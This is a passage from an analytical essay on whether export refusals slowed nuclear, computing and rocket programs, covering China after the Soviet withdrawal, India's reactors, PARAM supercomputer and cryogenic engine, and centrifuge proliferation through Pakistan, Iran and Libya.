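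The Lanzhou plant began producing 90% enriched uranium on 14 January 1964, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. This was nearly three and a half years after the last Soviet experts left. China tested its first atomic bomb nine months later, on 16 October 1964, using uranium from the plant.

The plutonium route took much longer. China stopped work on the unfinished Jiuquan plant after the Soviet departure, and the plant produced its first weapons-grade plutonium only in September 1968, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018). Concentrating on Lanzhou limited the delay to China's first bomb but postponed its second source of fissile material by several years.

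### A hydrogen bomb without expected help

China went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than any of the other four nuclear powers, which may seem to be the best evidence that losing Soviet help did little harm. It tested a 3.3-megaton hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967, 32 months after its first atomic test. Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, counts a smaller device tested on 28 December 1966 as the first hydrogen bomb, which shortens the gap to 26 months.

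China had never expected the Soviet Union to share hydrogen bomb technology. Liu Jie, who headed the Second Ministry in 1960, had asked the leader of the Soviet specialists about hydrogen bombs and received no satisfactory answers. He concluded that the Soviet Union would not help and that China had to start the research before it had built its first atomic bomb. In December 1960 the Institute of Atomic Energy set up a separate theory group to avoid distracting the people working on the atomic bomb. The group eventually grew to nearly 40 people.

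The 32 months between China's first atomic test and its hydrogen bomb test of June 1967 make the work look quicker than it was. The researchers had been studying the problem for nearly four years before the atomic test, and the June 1967 test came about six and a half years after their group was formed. They also had the government backing that French designers lacked until 1966. Zhou and Mao complained that even three to five years was too slow.

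Chinese researchers did most of the intellectual work themselves. One group borrowed a library's entire run of foreign newspapers since 1945, including the *New York Times* and *Pravda*, but found only a sentence crediting the American physicist Edward Teller with a brilliant idea, without describing it. Others spent about a year on an incomplete Soviet design that turned out to be a dead end, so what they had learned from the Soviet Union may have delayed them.

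China had some foreign help in building the hydrogen bomb, although Zhang says it had none. In 1958 Soviet experts had helped design a production line for fusion fuel at Baotou, in northern China, and many Chinese physicists had trained or worked with Soviet scientists. But the hydrogen bomb shows that by the mid-1960s China could solve a major weapons problem without a supplier giving it the solution.

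### The cost during the famine

When the Soviet specialists left, China was suffering a famine caused by the Great Leap Forward, a campaign Mao had launched in 1958 that included the collectivization of farming. The famine killed an estimated 20 to 30 million people, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The campaign also disrupted nuclear work. Research at the main weapons base slowed drastically, and an order to make Soviet equipment "more Chinese" added to the disruption.

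In 1961 Chinese officials debated whether they could justify continuing the program. Mao decided that it should go on even if the Chinese had to pawn their trousers. That July, with the country still short of food, the Central Committee ordered the health ministry to give the nuclear ministry about 20 senior medical researchers and 30 physicians, and to assign a Beijing hospital to the nuclear ministry's patients. The nuclear ministry also received a sanatorium and its own account for medical supplies.

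The bomb program used foreign equipment, transport, factories and some of China's best-trained people when all of them were scarce, though cancelling it would not have ended the famine, which farm policy had caused. The China Project describes the decision to continue as single-minded and callous.

The break with Moscow probably made China's nuclear program more expensive. China had to replace Soviet equipment and expertise, and it also had to worry about a Soviet attack on its nuclear sites, since Soviet engineers had helped build them and knew where they were. In response, China secretly built another weapons design center at Zitong, with many of its buildings underground. China might not have needed it if the alliance had survived.

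### Faster, slower or too late

China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, came five years and four months after the June 1959 letter, roughly on the schedule set by the ministry's eight-year plan. The ministry had allowed five years to master the technology and eight to have bombs in stock, so comparing the test date with the plan does not show that the Soviet withdrawal sped China up. The plan was also made after the letter, so it is little evidence of how fast China would have gone with continued Soviet help.

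Earlier forecasts are more useful, though not all of them are credible. In June 1958 Mao said that ten years would be enough for atom bombs, hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles, but in the same speech he said that China would certainly overtake the United States within ten years. The nuclear ministry's more cautious plan of March 1957 called for a small but complete nuclear industry before 1962. The September 1958 agreement set an even earlier date for the Soviet-aided projects. In June 1959 the Soviet specialists thought that China needed at least two more years, until mid-1961 or later, to produce fissile material.

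Lanzhou produced its first weapons-grade uranium about two and a half years after the earliest date implied by the Soviet specialists' estimate. If the plant had met that date, and China had still needed nine months to go from uranium to a test, it could have tested a bomb in the spring of 1962. That is probably too early, because the specialists said "at least" two years, large plants are usually finished late, and the Great Leap Forward would have caused problems even if every Soviet engineer had stayed. The withdrawal may account for a year or two of the delay, but nobody can precisely separate its effect from that of the famine.

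These timetables make it unlikely that the withdrawal brought the first test forward. The best argument that it did is Shen and Xia's view that the Soviet decision may have strengthened Mao's determination. Without the insult of 1959, China might have spread its resources across more projects or suspended the program in 1961. But Mao had wanted an independent bomb since at least January 1955, and he had authorized the program largely in response to American nuclear threats, which the Soviet withdrawal did not remove. According to The China Project, China had also begun a parallel effort before the cut-off in case Soviet aid ended.

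Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, later called the refusal to send the bomb model a blunder. He thought it came too late to stop China and left the Soviet Union without leverage. He was right that it came too late to stop the program, but the withdrawal of aid could still delay it. The loss of leverage is also plausible, although Moscow had been unable to control Mao even while it was providing aid, as the shelling of Jinmen showed.

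Shen and Xia conclude that the withdrawal hampered China's progress but that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the earlier aid. No other country would have supplied it. By the time the Soviet specialists left, China had uranium mines, a research reactor, a largely equipped enrichment plant and thousands of people who had worked with or learned from them. Those people kept their knowledge when Moscow stopped delivering equipment. If Moscow had refused to help in 1955, China would have had to develop all of this alone, and its first test would probably have come much later.

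### The official story of self-reliance

China's official histories give the Soviet Union much less credit, describing its support as so incomplete and inadequate that Chinese scientists and engineers had to develop the bomb through their own "single-handed efforts" (Ichikawa 2019, *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"*). This view spread to Japan and other countries, and Chinese leaders later drew on it to justify self-reliance in chips.

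The official account is right about the gaps in Soviet help. China never received the bomb model, the Soviet Union held back the diffusion barrier technology, and Chinese workers had to bring Lanzhou into production. But these gaps were only part of the relationship, and the official history is itself one of Shen and Xia's main sources for the agreements, deliveries and finished projects. Khrushchev had the opposite motive when he claimed that the Soviet Union had kept no secrets, since he could then take credit for China's success.

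Other foreign help may be missing from the official account. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that Qian Sanqiang, one of the program's leading physicists, visited East Germany in July 1959, where he supposedly learned about the wartime American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, the spy whose arrest had helped end Anglo-American talks in 1950. The evidence is weak because the claim seems to rest on a single book. Qian Sanqiang's years of study in Paris are much better established, as is the American training of Qian Xuesen, who led the missile program.

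China's independence was also narrower than Project 596 suggests. It could enrich enough uranium for its weapons, but it did not keep up with the most advanced enrichment technology. The Lanzhou plant still used Soviet-era diffusion technology when it operated commercially from 1980 to 1997. World Nuclear News' *China builds uranium enrichment centrifuge* reports that China then relied largely on Russian-supplied enrichment technology to fuel its growing number of nuclear power stations. The Russian technology was centrifuges, and China was depending on it half a century after the Soviet specialists who had been installing enrichment equipment at Lanzhou left.

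## India: reactors, supercomputers and rocket engines under three refusals

Canada stopped helping with India's reactors in 1974, the United States would not sell it the supercomputer it wanted in 1987, and Russia backed out of sharing rocket-engine technology in 1993. Because the same country had to respond each time, the effect of the technology is easier to see than in a comparison of different countries. Indian engineers had a working supercomputer within four years of the American decision, but they needed more than twenty years to fly the rocket engine successfully. Indian officials and scientists have often called such refusals a blessing in disguise, because India had to build what it would otherwise have bought.

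### Reactors after the 1974 test

India's nuclear program began with help from several countries. Its founder, Homi Bhabha, turned to a British former colleague for help with a small research reactor, Apsara, which started up in August 1956 on British fuel, according to the Centre for Air Power Studies (2024). Canada then helped India build a larger reactor, CIRUS, and the United States supplied its heavy water. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and absorbs few neutrons, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium. Such a reactor also makes plutonium efficiently. CIRUS started up in July 1960 and cost about $17 million, more than half of it Canadian aid, according to DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster*, a critical history of Canadian reactor exports. Canada later helped with a heavy-water power station in Rajasthan, and the United States helped build two 200-megawatt power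 reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay.

In May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion using plutonium from CIRUS. It called the test peaceful, but Canada broke off cooperation and abandoned the Rajasthan station before its second reactor was finished. The station was complete about six years later, according to The Electricity Forum. The United States stopped fuelling Tarapur after Congress tightened export law later in the decade, and France took over the supply. The main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules.

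India now had to make its own heavy water and fuel and design its own reactors. Goswami describes this as expensive work that took decades and diverted resources from other development goals. But India already had a working reactor of the Canadian type, which burns natural uranium, so its engineers did not have to master enrichment first. They reproduced the design and enlarged it, to 540 megawatts at Tarapur and then to 700 at Kakrapar in Gujarat. The first 700-megawatt unit at Kakrapar joined the grid in January 2021, according to Business India's *Safety vessel being installed in PFBR in Kalpakkam*.

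The refusal did not stop India from acquiring nuclear weapons. India tested them in May 1998, and ten years later the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from the rule against nuclear trade with countries that do not open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. The United States had pressed for the exemption, and India agreed in return to let inspectors into its civilian reactors. Goswami regards the 2008 US-India agreement as an acknowledgement that denial had failed.

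The exemption offers a rough test of how much the refusal had held back India's nuclear power. Indian reactors had been running well below capacity because the country mined too little uranium, and after the exemption India improved its supply by buying fuel from Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, France and Russia, according to BOOM. Canada, which had suspended nuclear cooperation with India in 1974, agreed to sell it 3,220 tonnes of uranium.

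Reactor construction did not pick up in the same way. India had a target of 20,000 megawatts by 2020, according to The India Forum (2019), and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh hoped foreign cooperation would double it. Anil Kakodkar, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to import 40,000 megawatts of reactors on top of those India built itself. A decade after the exemption, India had 6,780 megawatts, less than 2% of its total generating capacity. Nearly a third of that came from two Russian reactors at Kudankulam, which India had ordered before the exemption. In December 2011 parliament heard of a lower target of 14,600 megawatts by 2020–21, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in India*, which was still more than twice what India had by 2019.

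Foreign reactor makers disliked a 2010 Indian law that exposed them to claims after an accident. India's own manufacturers were late too, and in The Electricity Forum's *Indian government takes steps to get nuclear back on track*, a minister blamed them for delaying the first four 700-megawatt reactors. The refusal may explain some of that weakness, since Indian firms had spent 34 years with small orders and few foreign partners. But it can't have been the only constraint if so little was built after it was lifted.

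### Half the supercomputer India wanted

The United States had been reluctant to sell India large computers since the 1974 test. Venkataraman (1996), in *Parallel Computers*, called the result a "computer drought" that lasted through the late 1970s and the 1980s. He also blamed the shortage of foreign currency, pressure to buy Indian-made machines, and officials who knew little about computers. Venkataraman had helped found the defence research laboratory that built one of India's first parallel computers, but he thought the drought had caused an inertia in creative programming from which India had still not recovered.

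In the mid-1980s India asked to buy a Cray X-MP, an American supercomputer, to forecast the monsoon. American officials feared that India would use it to design nuclear weapons or let the Soviet Union learn from it. After a year of deadlock, negotiators tentatively agreed on safeguards in December 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. India had wanted the two-processor X-MP/24 but settled for the single-processor X-MP/14 in October 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The minister K. Natwar Singh told parliament in a written answer that the two models used identical processors (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A*, 1987). Each processor could perform at most about 200 million arithmetic operations a second (200 megaflops), so India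 got roughly half the processing power it had asked for.

Many accounts leave this sale out. C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India*, a presentation by the government centre that built India's own machine, describes the American sale as denied. Goswami dates the refusal to after the 1998 tests, seven years after the Indian machine was built.

India had grounds for complaint. The weather center's Cray came with strict conditions and stayed under American security until 1994, according to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996). Engineers working on combat aircraft and missiles could not use it. Cray also built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but officials in Washington argued over safeguards for two years. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) reported that India gave up in December 1992. The computer stayed in Cray's Wisconsin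 factory, where it was used to test spare parts.

### What the PARAM 8000 could do

The Indian government decided in 1987 to develop its own supercomputer. Patnaik, in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, attributes the decision to the delays over the Cray and to a belief that Indian scientists could do the work. In August 1988 the government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) and gave it three years and 375 million rupees, about $12 million, to build a machine with a peak speed of 1,000 megaflops.

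Cray's machines relied on a few extremely fast processors, which India could not make. C-DAC instead connected many ordinary processors and divided each problem among them. It had a 64-processor prototype in about two years and delivered the full PARAM 8000, with 256 processors, in the summer of 1991. The processors were transputers, chips with built-in links for exchanging data with their neighbours. They came from Inmos, a British company, so they fell outside the American embargo, as Geospatial World notes. By Patnaik's account, C-DAC developed everything except the chips.

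The PARAM 8000 met its target in theoretical peak speed, which was about 1,000 megaflops, compared with about 400 for the Cray X-MP/24. Its sustained speed in actual applications was only 100 to 200 megaflops. The Cray did not always run at its peak either, so the two machines may have been fairly close on problems that suited PARAM, but many calculations are hard to split among 256 processors. The X-MP was a 1982 design, so India had roughly matched a nine-year-old computer.

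C-DAC replaced the transputers with faster Intel chips in its next model. Auerbach reported in 1993 that the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had agreed to buy. Patnaik gives a sustained speed of only 100 to 200 megaflops for a 16-processor version, so Auerbach's comparison probably uses the theoretical peak of a much larger configuration. PARAM cost around $350,000, compared with $10 million for a basic Cray, and by 1996 C-DAC had sold 30 machines, four of them abroad.

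Customers had to adapt their own programs to PARAM. A former C-DAC engineer who had worked on the weather center's trial of its forecasting code on the machine said that the results were inexact and the performance unstable. Vijay Bhatkar, C-DAC's director, replied that the code had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had still met the benchmarks. Neither was neutral, because the engineer had since joined Cray's parent company and Bhatkar was defending his own product.

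Venkataraman's laboratory tried to replace an imported chip in its parallel computer, PACE, with its own processor for speeding up arithmetic. The design was three times as fast as the Motorola part it replaced, but no Indian plant could make it. The laboratory had to send the design abroad, and by the time the first chips arrived, newer processors were far ahead. The foreign manufacturer was also difficult to deal with when the laboratory wanted larger quantities. India could replace the supercomputer quickly because it did not also have to build its own semiconductor industry.

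American controls loosened for much the same reason. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) concluded that Washington could no longer control computers below a certain speed, because powerful microprocessors were on sale everywhere. They still saw some value in making a rival spend more and wait longer. The government relaxed the rules in 1996, and that year Digital Equipment shipped a supercomputer to the institute in Bangalore that had never received its Cray, according to The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998).

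India went back to buying foreign supercomputers when it could. Its main nuclear research center, which had built its own parallel computer, was already planning to buy a Cray in 1996. In 2018 the earth sciences ministry installed two Crays for weather and climate work, and they became the country's largest supercomputing resource, according to R&D World's *India's Ministry of Earth Sciences Deploys New Cray XC40 Supercomputers*. A national program that began in 2015 has installed 37 machines with about half their content made in India, by Goswami's count. He concedes that India is still far from being a leading producer.

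### The rocket engine India put off, then bought

A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, kept extremely cold. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) needed one to put two-tonne communications satellites into geostationary orbit. According to Frontline, India missed several chances to start early. A small team began work in 1971, but ISRO closed the project after 1974. In the mid-1970s a French company offered its cryogenic engine technology for 10 million rupees, and ISRO declined because it wanted its engineers to concentrate on another French engine, the Viking.

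ISRO resumed its studies in 1982 and tested a small engine in 1987 and 1988. It then estimated that developing a full engine on its own would take about 15 years and importing the technology six. Japan refused to sell, and negotiations with the United States failed. France now wanted 10 billion rupees, a thousand times its earlier price, and the finance ministry rejected the offer. In January 1991 the Soviet agency Glavkosmos agreed to supply two complete engine stages and the technology to make more for 2.35 billion rupees, or about $128 million.

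The deal broke the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the United States and six allies had set up in 1987. The guidelines restricted engines with a total impulse, meaning thrust multiplied by burning time, of 1.1 million newton-seconds or more. The Soviet engine had about 50 times that. Washington had also changed its law in November 1990 to require sanctions for such sales. ISRO official S. Chandrashekhar warned that the Soviet Union was too weak to resist American pressure, but nobody would listen to him, according to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026).

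He was right. In May 1992 the United States barred trade with both ISRO and Glavkosmos for two years. It also offered Russia, which had inherited the Indian contract, $400 million of work on a space station and a share of the commercial launch market. In July 1993 Russia told India it could not transfer the technology. According to the India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993), Yuri Koptev, the head of Russia's space agency, said good relations with Washington would bring in about $600 million, compared with $350 million from the Indian contract. His figure for the contract is far higher than Frontline's, but on either figure Russia gained by giving it up.

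Under a revised agreement, India eventually received seven flight-ready stages and two mock-ups for ground tests, but not the means to make them. The first launcher with a Russian stage flew in April 2001, but the stage's engine underperformed. India used six of the seven stages. Only two of the six launches succeeded, though ISRO's own booster motors caused two of the four failures.

American officials were mainly concerned that India would learn how to manufacture and join large rocket stages, knowledge it could possibly use in missiles. Their objection had little to do with using this particular engine in a missile. As The Wire Science points out, a cryogenic rocket takes days to fuel, which makes it a poor weapon. The refusal delayed India's work on a satellite launcher.

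### Twenty years to an Indian engine

India responded to the refusal by speeding up work on its own cryogenic engine, and it allocated almost half of its $330 million space budget for 1995–96 to the launcher, according to FlightGlobal. An Indian-built cryogenic stage first flew only in 2010, and the flight failed. The next attempt succeeded on 5 January 2014, twenty and a half years after the Russian withdrawal, which was longer than ISRO had expected to need on its own.

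The refusal probably delayed an Indian-made engine by less than the 17 years implied by ISRO's import estimate, which would have put one in service around 1997. The launcher was supposed to fly in 1995 or 1996 but did not fly until 2001, even with ready-made Russian stages, so ISRO's schedules were optimistic and the engine was not the only problem. If the technology transfer had gone ahead and run about as late, an Indian engine might have flown in the early 2000s, which would make the delay caused by the refusal about a decade.

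Buying the technology and then losing it may have been worse for ISRO than never being offered it. ISRO had a project report for its own engine in the late 1980s, and the government approved the engine's development in November 1990, two months before the Soviet contract. ISRO continued some of this work as a backup, but it planned to replace the purchased stages with Indian copies of the Soviet design. While it waited for the transfer, it lost several years of full effort on its own engine. The mock-ups and complete stages did give its engineers something to study, so the eventual Indian engine benefited from some Russian help.

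| Technology | Refusal | First Indian substitute | Time from refusal | Foreign help that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | Canada, 1974 | Second Rajasthan reactor, about 1980 | About 6 years | A working reactor of the same type |
| Supercomputers | United States, October 1987 | PARAM 8000, mid-1991 | Under 4 years | British, then American, processors |
| Cryogenic engine | Russia, July 1993 | Successful flight, January 2014 | 20.5 years | Seven complete stages and two mock-ups |

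These times show how much easier it was to replace a product when its hardest components were on open sale, though they do not measure how much harm each refusal did. C-DAC could buy 256 processors from a catalogue and replace any that failed. ISRO could not buy the critical parts of a cryogenic engine separately, and a single fault could destroy a whole launcher. The reactor builders had a foreign design to finish and copy, but then needed money, uranium and heavy industry to build it repeatedly.

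### Was denial a blessing?

Bhatkar made a typical version of the claim when he told Outlook India that great nations are not built on borrowed technology. Goswami writes in an essay for the Takshashila Institution that losing access to propulsion technology drove ISRO to innovate and eventually to undercut established launch companies on price. Both can point to real achievements. C-DAC, for example, had grown from a small team to 200 scientists and engineers by the end of 1992, and it might not have existed if the United States had sold India all the Cray supercomputers it wanted.

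Some Indian scientists also feared that imports would discourage their institutions from developing their own technology. In 1996 C. K. Raju, who had worked at C-DAC, predicted that laboratories would neglect their own computers once they had Crays, and that Washington might then deny them Crays again. The science journalist Gopal Raj, whom Frontline quotes, thought that buying the Viking had created an "import culture" in ISRO's engine group, which made the group too ready to buy the cryogenic engine.

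But the Viking engine is also good evidence against the claim. About 35 ISRO engineers spent a combined 100 years in France helping to develop it. ISRO made its own version, the Vikas, and used it in the Polar Satellite Launch Vehicle, the reliable rocket on which India's reputation for cheap launches mainly rests. India gained an independent capability from a supplier that was willing to teach. Because it lacked a cryogenic engine, India was still paying foreign companies to launch its two-tonne communications satellites when its own engine finally flew in 2014.

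## Uranium centrifuges: Pakistan, Iran, Libya and the record of twenty countries

The Indian cases follow one country through three technologies. The gas centrifuge allows a comparison of many countries on a single technology, since about twenty have acquired it. Most built it themselves, while a few bought or stole designs and parts, so their histories offer a rough test of how much outside help matters.

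The United States began refusing centrifuges to other countries before the machines worked well. In 1954 it prohibited a company in occupied Germany from selling some to Brazil, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2015). The design that later spread around the world came from the Soviet Union, where captured German and Austrian scientists helped to perfect it in 1953. American officials hired one of them, Gernot Zippe, to reproduce it in the United States in 1958. The US Atomic Energy Commission then released his reports because it doubted that the design had much potential and found it inconvenient to classify a foreigner's work. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, tells this story in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014). In 1960 the government reversed course and persuaded Western research programs to keep their centrifuge work secret.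 By then the reports were circulating internationally, and within a decade nine countries had successful programs.

Fear of depending on a supplier drove many of these programs. Most power reactors need enriched uranium, and in the 1950s and 1960s only the major nuclear-weapon states could sell it in useful amounts. The Netherlands, West Germany, Japan and others said they wanted centrifuges to fuel their own reactors. In 1973 the United States briefly stopped taking orders for enriched uranium because it feared that demand would exceed its capacity. Kemp thinks this strengthened the case for self-sufficiency, though most of the programs he lists had already begun.

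### Pakistan's French plant and Dutch centrifuge

Pakistan decided to develop nuclear weapons in about 1972 and pursued both plutonium and enriched uranium. France agreed to supply a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, but backed out later in the decade under American pressure. Jack Boureston, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, suggests that US pressure on such suppliers may have led Pakistan to concentrate on enrichment.

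The chronology only partly supports this theory. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch laboratory that did contract work for Urenco, a British-Dutch-German enrichment company. He gained access to classified centrifuge designs in 1974 and left for Pakistan in 1975, before France cancelled the plant. The cancellation therefore doesn't explain why Pakistan had a centrifuge program, but it may explain why that program became more important than the plutonium program, since Pakistan had lost the easiest way to get plutonium just as Khan was offering it enriched uranium.

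Analysts disagree about how much Pakistan gained from the stolen designs. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) argues that Pakistani industry was too weak to develop centrifuges without extensive foreign help. Khan relied on European businessmen, experts and manufacturers, and thirty years later the weapons program still needed imported spare parts, special materials and instruments. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* reaches a similar conclusion about Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea.

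Pakistan already had a centrifuge program when Khan's help arrived, and Kemp thinks it would probably have progressed faster without that help. Khan's drawings were for an advanced machine that was difficult to make, and they lacked important manufacturing specifications. Pakistani engineers had to make so many compromises that their version performed worse than the simpler machines other countries usually developed alone.

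Both accounts could be largely right. Albright and Hinderstein describe the program Pakistan had, which needed imports partly because Khan had brought home a complicated design. Kemp compares it with a simpler program Pakistan might have had. He draws partly on statements by the Pakistani program's former head and its chief scientist, who may have had reason to play down how much they relied on stolen drawings. Still, Kemp shows that a state can acquire a better design than it knows how to make.

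Pakistan could enrich enough uranium for weapons, which it tested in 1998, but it could not have kept the program running for long without foreign parts.

### How Khan turned imports into exports

Khan created his network to import what Pakistan's centrifuge program needed. He and his associates gradually began selling as well, and by the late 1990s they could offer whole centrifuges, the means to make more, and nuclear weapon designs. His main customers were Iran, Libya and North Korea. In October 1990 an intermediary also offered Iraq a bomb design and help with enrichment. Iraqi weapons officials suspected a trap but recommended asking for a sample. The Gulf War began three months later, and the Iraqis told inspectors they never received a sample.

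Albright and Hinderstein attribute the sales mainly to profit, but also to Khan's pan-Islamism and hostility to Western controls on nuclear technology. Refusals to supply Pakistan had helped create a supplier who ignored other countries' rules. This is a real drawback of denial, but it is hard to say what policy would have avoided it, because Western governments would have spread the technology themselves if they had sold enrichment plants openly.

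Western intelligence agencies had watched Khan since the late 1970s without stopping him. The United States had other priorities in its relations with Pakistan, and the Pakistani government worried that a crackdown would disrupt its own weapons program, which Khan partly controlled. Pakistan detained him in early 2004. He confessed, received a conditional pardon and was placed under house arrest.

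### Iran after its suppliers left

Before the 1979 revolution, Iran planned to buy a large civilian nuclear industry from Western companies. Afterwards, the West German builders of two power reactors at Bushehr left them unfinished, and France withheld enriched uranium from a plant Iran had invested in. Iranian officials have often cited the French refusal as a reason to make their own fuel. Their grievance was real, but it does not explain why they kept the resulting enrichment program secret for so long.

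Iran's centrifuge program began in 1985. In about 1987 Iran obtained centrifuge drawings and sample machines through Khan's network, and in 1994 and 1995 it received two containers of centrifuges that Pakistan no longer wanted. Drawings for a more advanced model followed. By Iran's account, its officials met with the network 13 times between 1994 and 1999. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programs, reported in November 2003 that Iran had acquired about 2,000 components and some partly assembled units from abroad.

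Iranian officials told the IAEA that they spent 1985 to 1997 trying to get a centrifuge to work. They then spent five years building and testing more before they began installing them at Natanz, in central Iran. An Iranian opposition group revealed the Natanz site in 2002, and inspectors visited in February 2003. Albright and Hinderstein believe that the network's help let Iran skip many difficult research steps. If so, the remaining steps took a very long time. Many countries without such help had needed only two or three years to develop a simpler machine. The war with Iraq, which lasted until 1988, may explain some of the difference, but not most of it.

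Iran went much further after Khan's network collapsed. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* reports that Iran has produced thousands of machines, and Jenkins's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* says it had about 19,000 by 2014. That number does not show how much imported material went into them, but Iran had clearly learned to make a machine it had once bought.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA the following month, which left inspectors unable to check what had survived. Centrifuge counts from before the attacks are therefore a poor guide to Iran's usable capability after them. Iran's independent capability also depends on the engineers and workshops that remain.

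After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq's leaders became more determined and started a centrifuge program that foreign intelligence agencies missed. Israel's 2007 bombing of a Syrian reactor ended Syria's program, because Syria had depended on North Korea for the reactor and could not rebuild it alone. Kemp concluded from these cases, more than a decade before the strikes on Iran, that an indigenous program is harder to destroy because its engineers keep their knowledge. By that reasoning, Iran in 2025 was a much harder target than Syria had been.

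### Libya's unopened boxes

Libya had money and a willing supplier but never had a working enrichment plant. It became interested in enrichment in the early 1980s and hired a European expert. Libyan officials later told the IAEA that they had gained some experience from this work but failed to produce a working centrifuge.

In 1997 Libya turned to Khan, whose network supplied 20 assembled centrifuges and most of the parts for another 200. Libya then ordered 10,000 machines of a more advanced model, a workshop to make more, and continuing help running the plant. Each machine had about 100 different components, so the network had to find roughly a million parts. The network sent two of the advanced machines as samples in September 2000, and one was unfit for enriching uranium.

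Khan's associates also gave Libya detailed documents for a nuclear weapon, apparently a Chinese design from 1966. China seems to have passed the design to Pakistan in the early 1980s, about two decades after the Soviet Union refused to give China a model bomb. The Libyans handed the documents to inspectors in two shopping bags from a Pakistani clothing shop. They said they had never assessed whether the documents were any good.

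In October 2003, American and British intelligence agencies arranged for centrifuge parts to be seized from a ship bound for Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons program that December. Nuclear Engineering International reports that when the IAEA inspected the centrifuge parts and workshop equipment in January 2004, everything was boxed and unopened.

Some essential parts for the advanced machines had not yet arrived, so the boxes are less damning than they look. Albright and Hinderstein thought that if the network had survived, Libya could have been producing significant amounts of highly enriched uranium by the end of the decade. That forecast depends on Libyan engineers being able, with foreign help, to run a complicated plant for years, and their earlier record gives little reason to think they could. In an interview with MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp named Libya as the clearest case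 of a state held back by its own political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions.

### Kemp's count of independent programs

Kemp compiled histories of 21 centrifuge programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He published the results in *International Security* in 2014. The article's abstract also cites previously secret studies by the American and British governments. One declassified American study, by the contractor Union Carbide, found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could build a small centrifuge plant in secret. But according to the National Security Archive, it would need help from a more experienced country to do so quickly.

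Accounts of Kemp's main result differ slightly. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, reports that 13 of 20 countries built enrichment facilities without outside help, while Nextgov reports 14. Kemp also gives 14 in his chapter in Sokolski's volume, published the same year, and adds that 17 of the 20 started with small, simple machines of a kind that export restrictions do not effectively control.

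The independent programs were small. In 1960 the United States and Britain each began work on the simple Soviet type of centrifuge, using engineers who knew essentially nothing about it. Neither program had more than 15 technical staff, and both had a design ready for mass production in about 15 months. Australia's program, the slowest, began with three people, never had more than six, and took almost six years. Across all the programs with known dates, developing a basic machine took an average of 25 months, with a standard deviation of 11 months. Most of this work was done in the 1960s and 1970s, so Kemp expects that a state starting today would find it easier.

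He concludes that technology controls can no longer prevent a determined and reasonably well-organized state from building centrifuges, and that governments should concentrate on why states want nuclear weapons. He would still keep the controls. They can force a state to develop the technology itself and spend time solving problems that a supplier would have solved. They also make high-performance centrifuges harder to acquire and still impede other ways of producing fissile material.

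Kemp's figures support a narrower conclusion than "denial doesn't work". Almost all the programs that began after 1960 used the reports the American government had published, so they were independent of foreign engineers and equipment but not of foreign knowledge. Because his chapter counts countries that succeeded in acquiring centrifuges, it is a poor basis for estimating how often attempts fail. The 25 months also exclude the time needed to make centrifuges in quantity, run them together and build a weapon. Kemp considers production a larger but technically easier task, though it took Iran many years.

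Using his count to judge refusals has another problem. Countries such as Sweden, Italy and Australia were rich or at least industrialized, and they never built bombs. Their success shows that engineers could develop a centrifuge without a supplier, but it doesn't show that a refusal made them faster.

### Why later bomb projects took longer

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans finds that later nuclear weapons projects took longer to reach a bomb than earlier ones, the opposite of what we would expect if the technology had become easier to master. He makes a few corrections to a list by the political scientists Sonali Singh and Christopher Way and includes only the 17 states that decided on a dedicated effort to build a nuclear explosive. He measures the time from that decision to the first successful test, the deployment of untested weapons, or the abandonment of the project.

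| Project began | Succeeded, with years taken | Abandoned, with years spent |
|---|---|---|
| 1942–1969 | United States 3, Soviet Union 4, Britain 6, France 6, China 9, Israel 15, India 10 | None |
| 1970–2001 | South Africa 5, Pakistan 18, North Korea 29 | South Korea 8, Libya 33, Yugoslavia 13, Brazil 12, Iraq 9, Syria 6 |

Iran's project, which Hymans dates from 1985, had lasted 26 years without a result when he wrote. All seven of the earlier projects succeeded, in seven to eight years on average. Only three of the ten later ones had succeeded, and those three took about 17 years on average.

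The higher failure rate is better evidence than the longer average. The average comes from only three countries, and without North Korea it drops to 11.5 years. If the six failures were distributed at random among the 16 finished projects, the chance of all six coming after 1970 would be about 1%. But the early group's perfect record depends partly on how Hymans classifies countries. He treats Nazi Germany, Sweden and Switzerland as having only explored the idea, so their decisions to stop do not count as failures. He accepts that some classifications may be wrong but says that other researchers' lists show the same trends.

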